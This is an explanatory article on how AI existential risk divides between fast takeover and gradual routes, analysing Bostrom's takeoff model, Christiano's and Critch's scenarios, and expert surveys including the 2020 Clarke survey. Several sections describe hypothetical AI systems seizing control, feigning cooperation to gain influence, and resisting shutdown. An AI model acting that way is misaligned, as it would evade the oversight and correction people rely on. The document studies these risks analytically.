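# How AI catastrophe risk is divided between fast takeover and gradual routes

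## What are the fast and gradual routes to an AI catastrophe?

Existential risk from artificial intelligence is the possibility that AI causes human extinction or permanently destroys most of humanity's potential. In the best known of the scenarios researchers have described, a single AI system improves itself very quickly, becomes more powerful than everyone who might oppose it, and seizes control before anyone can respond. In others, people hand work and decisions to many AI systems over years or decades, and at some point can no longer take them back. How much of the total probability belongs to each route matters because testing a model for dangerous capabilities before its release might prevent a sudden seizure of power but do little about a slow loss of economic and political influence.

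An existential catastrophe is human extinction or any permanent and drastic loss of humanity's future potential. The second part of the definition matters here because some gradual scenarios leave people alive and even prosperous. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) compares the philosopher Toby Ord's definition, which refers to the potential of humanity, with the philosopher Nick Bostrom's, which refers to the potential of "Earth-originating intelligent life". If a machine civilisation replaced humans and flourished, that would be a catastrophe under Ord's definition but perhaps not under Bostrom's. Most writing on AI risk, including Kasirzadeh's paper, defines the catastrophe in terms of humanity.

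### The fast takeover

The classic version of the sudden scenario comes from Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014). It begins with takeoff, the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level ability to far beyond it. By one standard, a fast takeoff lasts days to months and a slow one lasts years or longer. Bostrom called a takeoff fast if it took minutes to days, moderate if it took months or years, and slow if it took decades or centuries, according to *Superintelligence 6* (2014), Katja Grace's chapter summary for an online reading group. A two-year takeoff is therefore slow by the first standard but moderate by Bostrom's.

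Bostrom's reason for expecting speed rests on a simple relation:

rate of change in intelligence = optimisation power ÷ recalcitrance

Optimisation power is the effort that goes into improving the system, and recalcitrance is how much effort a given improvement takes. While human engineers supply a steady effort and recalcitrance stays the same, intelligence rises at a constant rate. Bostrom's "crossover" is the point after which the system supplies most of the effort. If that effort is proportional to the system's intelligence and recalcitrance stays the same, growth becomes exponential. If recalcitrance falls, growth is faster still. For these reasons, Bostrom thought a fast or moderate takeoff likely, though he did not rule out a slow one.

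Grace used an example to show how far an ordinary project is from crossover. Suppose Google's staff spend 0.5% of their working hours on web searches, and Google makes searching 10% faster. The staff save 0.05% of their time, and the next round of improvements goes 1.0005 times as fast as the last. The feedback exists but is negligible. Grace did not think Bostrom's argument held. She thought the most doubtful step came before crossover, in the assumption that heavy investment once AI reaches human level must either cause explosive growth directly or bring crossover close.

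If an intelligence explosion happens, the AI system may gain a decisive strategic advantage, meaning a lead in power large enough to allow complete world domination. *Scenarios and branch points to future machine intelligence* (2023) defines this advantage more strictly as having an effective countermeasure to every move opponents could make. Such a lead is hard to overturn because the leader also wins the competition for further resources.

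This is a catastrophe only if the system's goals are bad for people. An AI system is misaligned if it pursues goals that its developers or users did not intend. Kasirzadeh describes the two theses that usually support the worry about misalignment. The orthogonality thesis is that a system of any level of intelligence could have almost any final goal, so intelligence alone does not bring good intentions. The instrumental convergence thesis is that very different final goals lead to similar intermediate ones, such as staying in operation and acquiring resources. In Bostrom's well-known illustration, a superintelligent system whose only goal is to make paperclips might kill humans to prevent them from switching it off, or use their bodies as raw material. In an older example, which Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's textbook attributes to Marvin Minsky, a system takes over the Earth's resources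 to build supercomputers for proving the Riemann hypothesis.

A fast takeover is a catastrophe in which a rapidly improving misaligned AI gains a decisive strategic advantage and suddenly seizes control. Benthall's *Don't Fear the Reaper* (2017), which criticizes the argument for this risk, reconstructs it in three steps. The argument holds that improving machine intelligence is easy enough to lead to an intelligence explosion, that the explosion gives one system a decisive strategic advantage, and that this system then determines what happens to humanity. The danger comes from combining a predictably rapid takeoff with goals that nobody can predict.

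### The gradual routes

In gradual routes to catastrophe, humans lose control over years or decades, with or without a final seizure of power. Two of the most discussed come from *What failure looks like* (2019), by the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano. He thought the picture of a powerful, malicious AI system taking its creators by surprise was a stereotype, and that a real failure would probably look different.

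The first part of Christiano's essay is about goals that are easy to measure. Machine learning improves a system by trial and error, which requires a result that somebody can score. It is easier to score whether an argument persuaded a voter than whether it helped the voter find the truth, and easier to score reported crime than crime prevented. Institutions already tend to pursue the measurable version of what they want. Christiano worries that machine learning will make them far better at achieving that version but not at achieving their real aims. Police forces would eventually create a sense of security by suppressing complaints and hiding their own failures. Investors would own shares in increasingly profitable companies, while advisers manipulated them into believing their money was affecting the world.

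People would notice some of this and correct the measures. But the corrections would eventually become too complicated for human reasoning, and automated trial and error would take over making them. A state that stopped the process would fall behind economically and militarily. Many people would be getting richer, and informed observers could honestly disagree about whether anything had gone wrong. Christiano called this route "going out with a whimper", and there may be no identifiable date at which humans lose control.

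Christiano's other scenario concerns systems that seek influence. Training tries a vast number of behaviours and keeps those that score well. A system that sought influence for its own sake would also score well, because systems that perform well are given more of the world's work. Developers therefore cannot use the score to distinguish it from a system that has the intended goal, and giving more responsibility to systems that seem cooperative also rewards those that only pretend to be. Christiano did not claim to know how often training would produce influence-seeking systems, but he found it very plausible that they would appear by default. He was partly reassured that training modifies systems gradually, so it might settle on roughly the right goals before any system is sophisticated enough to gain from pretending.

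Influence-seeking systems would behave usefully for as long as humans could still remove them. The danger comes when society depends so heavily on automation that it could not recover from a "correlated automation failure", Christiano's term for many automated systems failing together. A war, natural disaster or serious cyberattack might then start a cascade, in which the first failures put other systems into conditions they had never met in training. After the crisis, the influence-seeking systems would be too capable for humans to remove. This is "going out with a bang", although Christiano also allowed for a bloodless version in which military leaders issue an order and find it ignored.

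Gradual disempowerment is the slow loss of human influence over the economy, the state and culture as AI replaces human participation in them. It can happen without any AI system seeking power. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that institutions which no longer need people will drift away from serving them. In the milder of two economic outcomes they describe, relative disempowerment, humans keep considerable wealth through capital ownership or redistribution, but their labour earns a share of national income that approaches zero, and most economic activity comes to serve purposes irrelevant to them. In the more severe outcome, absolute disempowerment, AI systems outbid humans for land, energy and raw materials until people struggle to meet basic needs in a nominally rich economy. Kulveit and colleagues regard even the milder outcome as an enormous loss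 of human potential, though it would not count as a catastrophe under a definition limited to extinction.

Andrew Critch's *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021) describes scenarios in which humanity dies out although no single person or machine is the cause. A multipolar failure is a catastrophe caused by interactions among many AI systems or their owners, with no single one dominant. In Critch's "production web", companies automate fully and trade more and more with one another, until they can run without input from businesses outside the web. The systems pursue output, or some equally crude measure of success, and competition punishes any firm that holds back. They eventually consume resources that people need but machines don't, such as drinking water and atmospheric oxygen.

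Kasirzadeh proposes an "accumulative" hypothesis, which she contrasts with the "decisive" picture of one abrupt event. AI causes a long series of smaller harms, including manipulation, security breaches, mass surveillance and economic disruption. Each is survivable, but together they weaken institutions and trust until a modest shock sets off an irreversible collapse. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, groups this account with that of Kulveit and colleagues, and objects that both show a society sliding towards disaster without meaningful opposition. The objection may apply to both, but Kasirzadeh's account ends in a sudden collapse, whereas the gradual disempowerment that Kulveit and colleagues describe need not involve any sudden event.

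### Speed, number and suddenness

The distinction between fast and gradual routes conflates how quickly AI capability grows, whether one AI system or many take part, and whether humans lose control suddenly. These questions can be answered separately, and writers have constructed scenarios that mix the answers.

Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster, described one such case in 2019. In his scenario, AI progress is much faster than today's but has no sudden jump, and many AI systems operate across the economy. One of them buys more computing hardware and puts more effort into improving itself. Its lead widens until it can defeat all opposition. The ending resembles Bostrom's, but it happens in a world that AI has already transformed.

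Critch's "flash economy" is another mixed case, combining a fast jump in capability with a loss of control through dependence, and no single system ever rules. Several systems become superintelligent within months, slowly enough for capabilities to spread between them, and they agree to divide the Earth rather than fight. During the first year, people receive free housing and food. By the second, they depend completely on the machine economy, and its factories are too well defended for anyone to stop them. The resources that humans need then dwindle.

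| Growth of capability | One AI or many | Loss of control | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | One | Sudden | Bostrom's self-improving system |
| Fast | Many | Over a year or two, through dependence | The flash economy |
| Slow | One | Sudden | Kokotajlo's system that pulls ahead of its rivals |
| Slow | Many | Sudden, after years of growing reliance | The correlated automation failure in *What failure looks like* |
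| Slow | Many | Gradual | Gradual disempowerment, in Kulveit and colleagues |

Only Bostrom's scenario meets every part of the definition of a fast takeover. Christiano's automation failure ends violently, but it is a gradual route because the dependence that makes it fatal builds up over years. The flash economy and Kokotajlo's scenario don't fit well in either category, and someone who moves them from one to the other changes how the risk is divided without changing any belief about the future.

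Researchers therefore classify the routes differently. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes gradual loss of control as mainly involving many agents and non-linear effects, with no single agent causing one defining event. Jedlička lists the philosopher Joe Carlsmith's report on power-seeking AI among accounts in which AI systems rapidly seize control, but Carlsmith has said that he meant its analysis to cover fast and slow takeoffs, and one system or several. Christiano treated the routes as partly continuous. He wrote that with a fast enough takeoff, his expectations would move towards the stereotype, and much the same problems would play out inside one AI laboratory instead of across the world.

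### The share of risk

A route's share of the risk is the probability of catastrophe by that route divided by the total probability of catastrophe. Suppose someone puts 6% on a fast takeover and 4% on all the gradual routes together, counting no possible future under both. The total is 10%, so the fast share is 6 ÷ 10, or 60%. This share is a conditional probability, because it is how likely this person thinks a fast takeover is if an AI catastrophe occurs.

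Two people can assign the same share of AI catastrophe risk to a fast takeover and still disagree about the total risk. Someone who puts 6% on a fast takeover and 4% on the gradual routes has a fast share of 60% and a total of 10%. Someone who puts 0.6% on a fast takeover and 0.4% on the gradual routes has the same fast share, but a total of only 1%. People often call the total P(doom), an informal term that they define in different ways.

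Estimates of each route's share of the risk count either only catastrophes that come from misalignment or all AI catastrophes, including wars that AI makes possible or worse and deliberate misuse by people. *Scenarios and supporting arguments*, a page from AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, illustrates the wider set. It lists malign AI agents that take control, whether fast or slowly, alongside AI that empowers people with destructive aims, accidents with powerful new technologies, and competition whose results nobody wants.

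If the person in the example also puts 5% on war and misuse, the wider total is 15%, and the fast share falls from 60% to 40% (6 ÷ 15), even though the probability of a fast takeover is still 6%. The wider share equals the narrow share multiplied by the fraction of all AI catastrophes that misalignment accounts for, here 10 ÷ 15. Readers therefore need to know which denominator a survey or researcher used to interpret a reported share.

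It is also unclear which catastrophes the narrow denominator should include. Kulveit and colleagues argue that aligning each AI system with its designers' intentions would not be enough to prevent gradual disempowerment. Humanity could lose its influence even if every system did what its owner wanted, so a strict count of misalignment catastrophes would exclude one of the main gradual routes.

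## How did safety researchers divide the probability in the 2020 survey?

In August 2020, Sam Clarke, Alexis Carlier and Jonas Schuett asked researchers in AI safety and governance to suppose that AI had caused an existential catastrophe, and to estimate the probability that each of several scenarios was the cause. Their summary, *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios* (2021), is the most direct evidence of how specialists divided the risk at that time. AI Impacts' *AI Risk Surveys* (2023) lists only one other survey of safety and governance experts, which was about the size of the risk rather than the route it would take.

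### The respondents and the question

Clarke and his colleagues sent the survey to 135 people and received 75 replies (56%). They invited independent researchers and staff at organisations such as the Future of Humanity Institute, the Center for Human-Compatible AI and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). The blogger Scott Alexander, who had seen the unpublished full paper, noted in Astral Codex Ten's *Updated Look At Long-Term AI Risks* that these people were already concerned about AI and worked on the danger for a living. Their answers therefore can't be taken to represent those of machine learning researchers in general.

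The organisers used Bostrom's broad definition of an existential catastrophe, which concerns all intelligent life that originates on Earth, not only humanity. They counted a catastrophe as "due to AI" if humanity could have avoided it by developing, deploying or governing AI differently. This includes disasters that AI causes directly, disasters that would not have happened without it, and futures in which humanity survives but uses AI so poorly that it falls permanently and drastically short of what it could have achieved. One of the organisers gave this wording in the discussion under Rob Bensinger's *Existential risk from AI survey results* (2021), which reports a different survey.

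Taken literally, the definition even includes a nuclear war that would not have happened if someone had built a well-designed AI to prevent it. The organisers told a reader who raised this case that they had meant to include it but should have said so in the instructions. One respondent remembered being unsure whether to count such catastrophes.

Respondents then estimated the probability of five named scenarios and of "other scenarios". In "Superintelligence", a single AI system with goals hostile to humanity quickly becomes capable of complete world domination, and the future contains very little that people value. Two more scenarios came from Christiano's *What failure looks like*. In one, influence-seeking systems eventually fail catastrophically, and in the other, the pursuit of easy-to-measure goals reduces human influence over the future. The last two were a war between humans that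 developments in AI made possible or made worse, and deliberate misuse of AI outside such a war.

### Medians and means

Clarke and colleagues published ranges for the five named scenarios instead of a figure for each. More exact means for some of them appeared later in a comment under Clarke and Martin's *Distinguishing AI takeover scenarios* (2021). The table combines both sets of figures. Each is the probability of a scenario given that an AI catastrophe has occurred.

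| Scenario | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| "Superintelligence" | 10–12.5% | 16% |
| Influence-seeking systems | 10–12.5% | 16% |
| Easy-to-measure goals | 10–12.5% | 18% |
| War | 10–12.5% | 15–18% |
| Misuse | 10–12.5% | 15–18% |
| Other scenarios | 20% | 25% |
| The first three together | 50% | 49% |
| War and misuse together | not published | 26% |

Alexander was surprised that war and misuse did not rank higher. He reasoned that people could do great harm with AI before anyone built a superintelligent system, so these more ordinary disasters could happen first.

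The six medians add up to between 70% and 82.5%, although the options cover every possibility. They fall short of 100% because a median is the middle answer, which stays the same however high the answers above it are. If most people give a scenario a low probability and a few give it a very high one, the median will be well below the mean.

Clarke and colleagues describe, for another purpose, an extreme case that shows this. Respondents form six equal camps, and each camp puts 100% on a different option. Every person's answers add up to 100%, and the mean for every option is about 17%. But each option gets 0% from five-sixths of respondents, so all six medians are zero.

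The same effect explains why the median for the three misalignment scenarios together is 50%, although their separate medians add up to no more than 37.5%. Respondents who assigned little probability to one scenario often assigned much more to another, and only the combined figure reflects this.

The means, by contrast, add up to more than 100%. The three misalignment scenarios and "other" account for 75%, and war and misuse add at least 15% each, which makes at least 105%. The 26% reported for war and misuse together is also too low, since two means of at least 15% should add up to at least 30%.

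The most likely explanation is that different people answered different questions. Clarke wrote in the discussion under the summary that he and his colleagues had asked respondents not to estimate any scenario they had thought about for less than an hour. If everyone had answered every question, the sum of the means would equal the mean of the sums, and there would be no gap apart from rounding. With blanks, each scenario's mean comes only from people who had spent time on that scenario. *Lessons learned running the survey on AI existential risk*, the organisers' later account of their mistakes, warns that people who have thought about a scenario at length are likely to take it more seriously. That would raise the separate means and push their total above 100%.

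The 26% may be an average over respondents who answered both questions. It may also be a remainder, since subtracting 49% for the misalignment scenarios and 25% for "other" from 100% leaves exactly 26%. The published figures aren't enough to tell which.

### How far individuals disagreed

Hardly any of the researchers thought the scenarios were about equally likely, even though the medians were similar. An even split would give each of the six options about 17%, but 96% of respondents gave 10% or less to at least one scenario, 89% to at least two, and 64% to at least three. About half gave 5% or less to at least two. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, likewise wrote in Alignment Newsletter's *Newsletter #152* that the scenarios came out roughly equal even though individual researchers were opinionated.

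Every scenario also had at least one respondent who gave it 70% or more. For "Superintelligence", a quarter of the answers were at or below 5% and a quarter were at or above 20%. Answers for this scenario were, on average, 13 percentage points from the mean. That distance would be zero if everyone agreed and about 28 points if respondents formed the six camps described above, so opinion on "Superintelligence" was roughly midway between agreement and complete polarisation. Across all six options, the average distance ranged from 9 to 18 points.

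Respondents did not form clear camps, and Clarke reported only weak correlations between the probabilities they gave to different scenarios. He thought the rule about skipping unfamiliar scenarios might have hidden stronger correlations. According to Alexander, respondents in government and policy work worried more about war and misuse, while those in technical work worried more about AI systems pursuing the wrong goals. He estimated the gap at roughly 10% against 15%, from graphs he found hard to read.

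Respondents also had little confidence in their own numbers. Their median certainty was 2 on a scale from 0 (they had picked their answers at random) to 6 (they were as certain as they would be of the odds on a fair die). Shah took the disagreement as a reason to distrust surveys of the total risk as well.

### The share of "Superintelligence"

"Superintelligence" is the only option that closely matches a fast takeover, so its share is the nearest thing in the survey to a fast share. Among all AI catastrophes, its mean is 16%. Among the three misalignment scenarios, its share is:

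16 ÷ (16 + 16 + 18) = 32%

So respondents as a group assigned about a third of this narrower total to the fast takeover and about two-thirds to Christiano's two scenarios. This calculation excludes the doubtful figures for war and misuse.

The result depends on the kind of average. Dividing the median for "Superintelligence" by the median for all three scenarios together gives only 20% to 25%, because the few very high answers have little effect on the medians.

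Neither ratio is the share a typical respondent would have given. Suppose one person puts 40% on "Superintelligence" and 40% on Christiano's scenarios, while another puts 2% and 18% on them. Their fast shares are 50% and 10%, which average 30%. The ratio of their means is 42%, because the first person puts more probability on misalignment and so carries more weight. Working out the typical individual share would require each person's answers, which the organisers had promised respondents that nobody outside the team of three would see.

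The "other" category adds much more uncertainty. It had the highest median and mean, and according to the comment under Clarke and Martin, at least a few respondents used it for variants of the three misalignment scenarios. If the whole 25% were fast takeovers, the fast share would rise to 41 ÷ 74, or 55%. If it were all gradual misalignment, the share would fall to 16 ÷ 74, or 22%. Both extremes are unrealistic. The commenter estimates that AI takeover scenarios cover between 50% and 75% of the total probability, and probably closer to 50%, which suggests that most of "other" was something else. The fast share is therefore probably closer to a third than to either extreme.

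The same respondents also estimated the total probability of an existential catastrophe due to AI, and their answers ranged from 0.1% to 100%, according to Astral Codex Ten. The median was 10% and the mean was 23%. For the next 50 years alone, the median was 5% and the mean 12%. Multiplying the mean total by the mean for "Superintelligence" gives a little under 4% for a fast takeover (0.23 × 0.16). This is a rough estimate, because the respondents most worried about AI may have weighted the scenarios differently from the rest.

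### Problems with the scenarios

The description of "Superintelligence" combined a single system, hostile goals and a rapid rise to power. That option did not fit the view of a respondent who expected AI to improve within weeks but several systems to emerge together. Critch's flash economy, published after the survey, is one such scenario. The 16% therefore does not measure how likely respondents thought a fast takeoff was, and some of the probability they gave the other options may cover scenarios in which AI develops very quickly.

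The scenario's name may have added to the confusion. Clarke and colleagues later thought it had probably been a mistake to call it "Superintelligence", because Bostrom's book of that name describes many other scenarios. Even a careful reader could read the option more broadly than it was worded. For example, Alexander summarized it as involving "one (or a few)" superintelligent AI systems, while the survey described only one.

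The influence-seeking scenario could instead make the two-thirds for Christiano's scenarios an overestimate of the gradual routes. It counts as gradual because years of growing dependence on automation come first, but the survey's short description includes no timescale. Someone who expected a group of AI systems to seize power within months could reasonably have chosen it.

When respondents estimated the probability of the scenario about easy-to-measure goals, they had to exclude any case in which "Superintelligence" or the influence-seeking scenario also happened. A long decline in human control that ended with a seizure of power therefore counted as one of those two scenarios. The survey had no similar rule to separate "Superintelligence" from the influence-seeking scenario. Kokotajlo's story, in which one of many AI systems slowly pulls ahead of its rivals and then defeats them, could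 count as either, or as "other".

The organisers knew that the scenarios overlapped. Before sending out the survey, they held about ten calls in which a tester completed it while thinking aloud. Some testers wanted the scenarios to be mutually exclusive, but when the organisers made a change one tester had suggested, the next would ask for the earlier version back. Several respondents later complained about the overlap. In 2023, a reader named Maxime Riché argued that the overlap between the misalignment scenarios and the two involving war and misuse was probably small. If he is right, the survey's division between misalignment and deliberate harm is fairly reliable, and more reliable than its division between fast and gradual misalignment.

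The survey had no specific option for some gradual routes, including gradual disempowerment. The closest option was the scenario about easy-to-measure goals, but gradual disempowerment does not require AI systems to pursue the wrong goals. A respondent who worried about it would have had to choose "other". Clarke and colleagues report that most of the scenarios people described under "other" had no public write-up.

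### Problems with the sample and the analysis

The sample may have underrepresented those who most expected a fast takeover. Of the 43 respondents who named an employer, only one worked at MIRI, though some of the 32 who gave no affiliation could have worked there too. MIRI's co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky and Bostrom were the first to describe the classic scenario. The organisers did not approach OpenAI or DeepMind, the companies whose staff were closest to the most advanced systems.

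Respondents chose probabilities from a list instead of typing their own. For the question about total risk, the list had fourteen options below 10%, then rose in steps of five percentage points from 10% upwards. Bensinger thought that seeing so many low options would make respondents think low answers were normal. If the scenario questions used the same list, a median of 12.5% is the midpoint between neighbouring answers of 10% and 15%. Medians that all fall between 10% and 12.5% may then look more alike than the underlying opinions were.

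*Lessons learned running the survey on AI existential risk* describes several weaknesses in the survey's methods. None of the organisers had experience with surveys, and they had not registered their hypotheses or analysis in advance. They had mostly hoped that interesting patterns would appear in the data. This is a bigger problem for broad conclusions than for the averages, which only describe what respondents answered. The organisers also acknowledged that vague concepts may have led respondents to interpret the same question differently without anyone noticing. With hindsight, they would have included more open questions, and they thought they should have considered interviews.

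These opinions also date from August 2020, more than two years before ChatGPT's release. Most of the scenarios other than "Superintelligence" had become prominent only in the previous four years or so, and 69% of respondents said they already gave "Superintelligence" a lower probability than when they entered the field.

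## What do other surveys of experts and forecasters show about the split?

Most other surveys about the dangers of AI asked for one total probability, with no breakdown by route. In 2020, Clarke and his colleagues asked respondents to divide the risk among scenarios. No survey from 2025 or 2026 appears to have repeated this, and none seems to have offered gradual disempowerment as an option. Several surveys did ask how fast AI would improve, or which dangers worried people most. Those answers are somewhat relevant to the split, but they don't measure each route's share of the risk.

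### Totals from AI researchers

In 2012 and 2013, Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom sent a brief questionnaire to four groups of experts, and they published the results in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2016). The median estimate was a 50% chance that high-level machine intelligence would arrive by around 2040 to 2050, and a 90% chance by 2075. The experts expected superintelligence to follow in less than 30 years. They put the chance that this would turn out "bad" or "extremely bad" for humanity at about one in three.

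Neither answer shows which route respondents expected. A gap of less than 30 years could mean a week or 25 years, so it fits both a fast takeoff and a slow one. The one-in-three figure includes outcomes that are bad but not catastrophic. A respondent who expected a quick takeoff and a bad outcome might still have thought the harm would come from war or misuse.

AI Impacts has run the largest and longest series of surveys. Since 2016, Grace has led four rounds, surveying researchers who publish in the main AI conferences and journals. For each round, the table gives the median probability of an extremely bad outcome and the year by which respondents collectively saw a 50% chance that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people.

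| Survey | Respondents | Median probability of an extremely bad outcome | Even chance of machines that can do every task |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 5% | 2061 |
| 2022 | 738 | 5% | 2059 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 5% | 2047 |
| December 2024 | 1,580 | 10% | 2042 |

The medians come from two differently worded questions. AI Impacts' *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* (2022) gives the 2016 and 2022 figures, which are for the chance that the long-run effect on humanity is "extremely bad (e.g., human extinction)". The 2023 and 2024 figures are for the chance that progress in AI leads to human extinction or a similarly severe and permanent loss of human power. The 1,321 people who answered that question in 2023 gave a mean of 16.2%, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), a study in which an audience at Harvard answered an adapted version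 of the question.

AI Impacts published the December 2024 survey in September 2026 as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian press report, describes the sample. AI Impacts emailed 19,874 addresses of researchers who had published at six leading venues in 2023 and received 2,052 replies (about 10%). It then removed people it had invited by mistake, which left 1,580. Staff at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented, because those companies now publish less at these venues.

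The median doubled from 5% to 10% between 2023 and 2024, but the mean rose only from 16.2% to 18.3%. People tend to answer such questions in round numbers, so a fairly small change in opinion could have doubled the median. When AI Impacts combined the answers to three versions of the question, 51% of respondents gave at least 10% and 26% gave at least 25%.

Someone who gives disempowerment a 10% chance might be imagining it happening in an afternoon or over a century. AI Impacts' *FAQ* on its methods compares four wordings of the extinction question, which drew similar answers. That similarity makes it less likely that one odd phrase produced the totals, but it also suggests that respondents may have been reacting to the general idea of a disaster, with little regard for how the question defined it.

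Respondents to the December 2024 survey gave an even chance that machines would be able to do every task by 2042, but an even chance that every occupation would be automatable only by 2098. The 56-year gap can't be taken as an estimate of how long a takeoff would last, because a machine that does every task better and more cheaply than a person should be able to do any job made up of those tasks. According to Portfolio, the organisers are unsure why the gap is so large, but they think differences in definition and phrasing explain part of it.

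### Why the chance of an intelligence explosion is not a share of risk

AI Impacts also asked researchers about an intelligence explosion, using three versions of the question, which *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) reproduces. In one version, respondents say how likely this argument is to be broadly correct: if AI systems do nearly all research and development, each improvement will speed up the next, and within five years technological progress could become more than ten times as fast.

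Their answers cover all possible futures, while the fast share covers only the futures that end in catastrophe. Suppose two people imagine 100 equally likely futures, and each expects an intelligence explosion in 50 of them and a catastrophe in 10. The first person thinks explosions are very dangerous, and expects eight of the ten catastrophes to follow one. The second thinks a rapid change would alarm governments into acting while a slow one would lull them, and expects only two of the ten to follow an explosion. Both would tell AI Impacts that the chance of an explosion is 50%, but the fast share is 80% for the first person and 20% for the second.

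The 80% can't be read as the share for fast takeover, because a sudden jump in AI capability can also lead to other outcomes. Critch's flash economy begins with such a jump, but no single system seizes control. People with a sudden lead in AI might also use it to take power for themselves. The AI Impacts question also allows more time than a fast takeoff would take, if "fast" means days to months, since a feedback loop that builds up over four years would satisfy it.

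Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers from leading AI companies and universities in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*. Twenty of them named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks. But the concerns they raised most often were the concentration of power and AI-assisted progress accelerating out of public view, rather than a machine takeover. Academics were more sceptical of explosive growth than researchers at the companies. If that difference holds more widely, the AI Impacts surveys probably understate how likely company researchers think an intelligence explosion is.

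A survey by the news site Cybernews comes closer to linking self-improvement with danger. Between 1 and 9 October 2026, it asked 103 AI researchers how plausible it was that a self-improving system would pose a major risk to humanity within five years. According to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, 30.4% thought it very plausible, 33.3% somewhat plausible and 7.8% not plausible at all. These answers show how dangerous respondents thought self-improving AI would be if it existed, but to calculate a fast share we would need to know how likely a self-improving system is to be responsible if a catastrophe happens. The percentages are also shares of respondents, not probabilities that respondents gave.

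### Forecasting panels and time limits

The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) collects numerical predictions from experts, forecasters with good track records, and the public. In its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, forecasters put the chance that AI causes human extinction this century at roughly 3%. This figure covers only extinction, so it excludes many gradual scenarios and any fast takeover that people survive.

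Panellists in FRI's newer Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) considered slow and rapid scenarios for AI progress up to 2030. In the rapid one, AI outperforms every human software engineer and reduces years of research to days or weeks. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's* (2025) recounts that FRI first reported that the average expert saw a 23% chance of rapid progress and a 28% chance of slow progress. FRI later corrected the wording to match the question it had asked. The new version, quoted in a comment under FRI's *Introducing LEAP*, is that the average expert thinks 23% of panellists will say in 2030 that the world most closely resembles the rapid scenario.

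The two statements aren't equivalent, because an expert who is certain that progress won't be rapid, but who expects 23% of the panel to describe it that way, would give the same answer as one who sees a 23% chance of rapid progress that everyone would recognise. In either case, the forecast covers only progress before 2030, not how long the step from human-level AI to superintelligence would take or what would happen afterwards.

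In late spring 2026, FRI asked for the probability that AI would cause a disaster killing at least 10% of the world's population, according to Insider.gr's Greek version of a Bloomberg article. This threshold is easier to check than "permanent disempowerment", but it excludes a bloodless seizure of power and the milder form of gradual disempowerment, in which people keep their lives and much of their wealth. It would include a future in which machine industry slowly uses up drinking water, once enough people had died.

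Deadlines also affect the split. The time horizon made a difference in FRI's 2024 study, which paired AI sceptics with people concerned about AI. A deadline excludes every catastrophe that would happen after it, and slow catastrophes are more likely to happen late, so a deadline should raise the fast share. Suppose someone puts 6% on a fast takeover and 6% on the gradual routes, and places all of the first 6% but only a third of the second before 2050. The fast share is 50% with no deadline, but 75% (6 ÷ 8) for catastrophes before 2050.

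Some recent surveys ask about catastrophe before a fairly early date. The newspaper Svenska Dagbladet asked 50 Nordic researchers and experts about the risk of extinction, or a comparable loss of human control over the future, before 2050. Omni's *Forskare är splittrade kring risken för möjlig AI-katastrof* reports that three mathematics professors at Chalmers University in Gothenburg put the risk at 60% to 80%, while others thought it low or too uncertain to estimate. Someone who expected humans to lose control over the course of a century could have given a very low number and still been extremely worried.

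### Surveys that compare different dangers

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed recent comparison. It reports a Delphi study run in late 2025, in which experts answered anonymously, saw one another's answers and reasons, and could then revise their own. Over three rounds, 272 experts estimated how severe the harm from each of 24 AI risks would be by 2030. The most severe level was a catastrophe, such as more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or the global collapse of democracy.

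The experts estimated that if organisations and governments took no additional measures against AI risks, dangerous AI capabilities would have a 21.5% chance of causing a catastrophe, and competition between developers or states a 16.6% chance. They gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance. With practical safety measures, they still put five above 10%, including dangerous capabilities, the centralisation of power, and inequality and unemployment.

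Dividing one of these figures by their sum would not give a share of existential risk. The 18 highest add up to at least 180%, because several catastrophes could happen in the same five years and a single event could belong under several headings. Saeri and colleagues defined dangerous capabilities to include harm from misuse, misalignment or accident. Competition is more a cause than a route, since a race could lead one company to release a system that seizes power or push a whole economy into depending on machines. The threshold is also far below an existential catastrophe. A stock market crash could cost $100 billion, and a war that killed two million people would leave humanity's long-term potential mostly intact.

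The study shows that specialists take slower social and political harms seriously even over five years. It doesn't show how they would rank those harms over a century, or how often they expect those harms to end in a permanent loss of control.

Other surveys have asked researchers which danger worries them most. In the Cybernews survey, 37.9% chose malicious use as the main danger of the next ten years, 28.2% chose structural effects such as economic disruption and weakened institutions, and fewer chose misalignment, according to Alliancy's *L'IA menace-t-elle l'humanité ?*. In another survey of AI researchers, described by Ananya Karanam of University College London, 3% were most worried about an out-of-control AI threatening human existence, 11% about malicious use and 7% about jobs.

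These percentages can differ greatly from the probabilities respondents would assign. If every respondent attributed 40% of the danger to misuse, 35% to misalignment and 25% to structural effects, all of them would choose misuse, and misalignment would score zero. Worry also depends on timing and on how bad an outcome would be. A researcher might reasonably worry more about job losses next year than about a small chance of extinction in 2070.

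In February 2026, the organisers of the Summit on Existential Security, a meeting for AI safety leaders, surveyed its attendees. *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk, AGI timelines* reports the answers of the 59 who agreed to share them. Their median probability of human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100 was 25% and the mean was 34%, with individual answers from 5% to 95%. The survey did not ask them to divide that probability between fast takeover and gradual routes.

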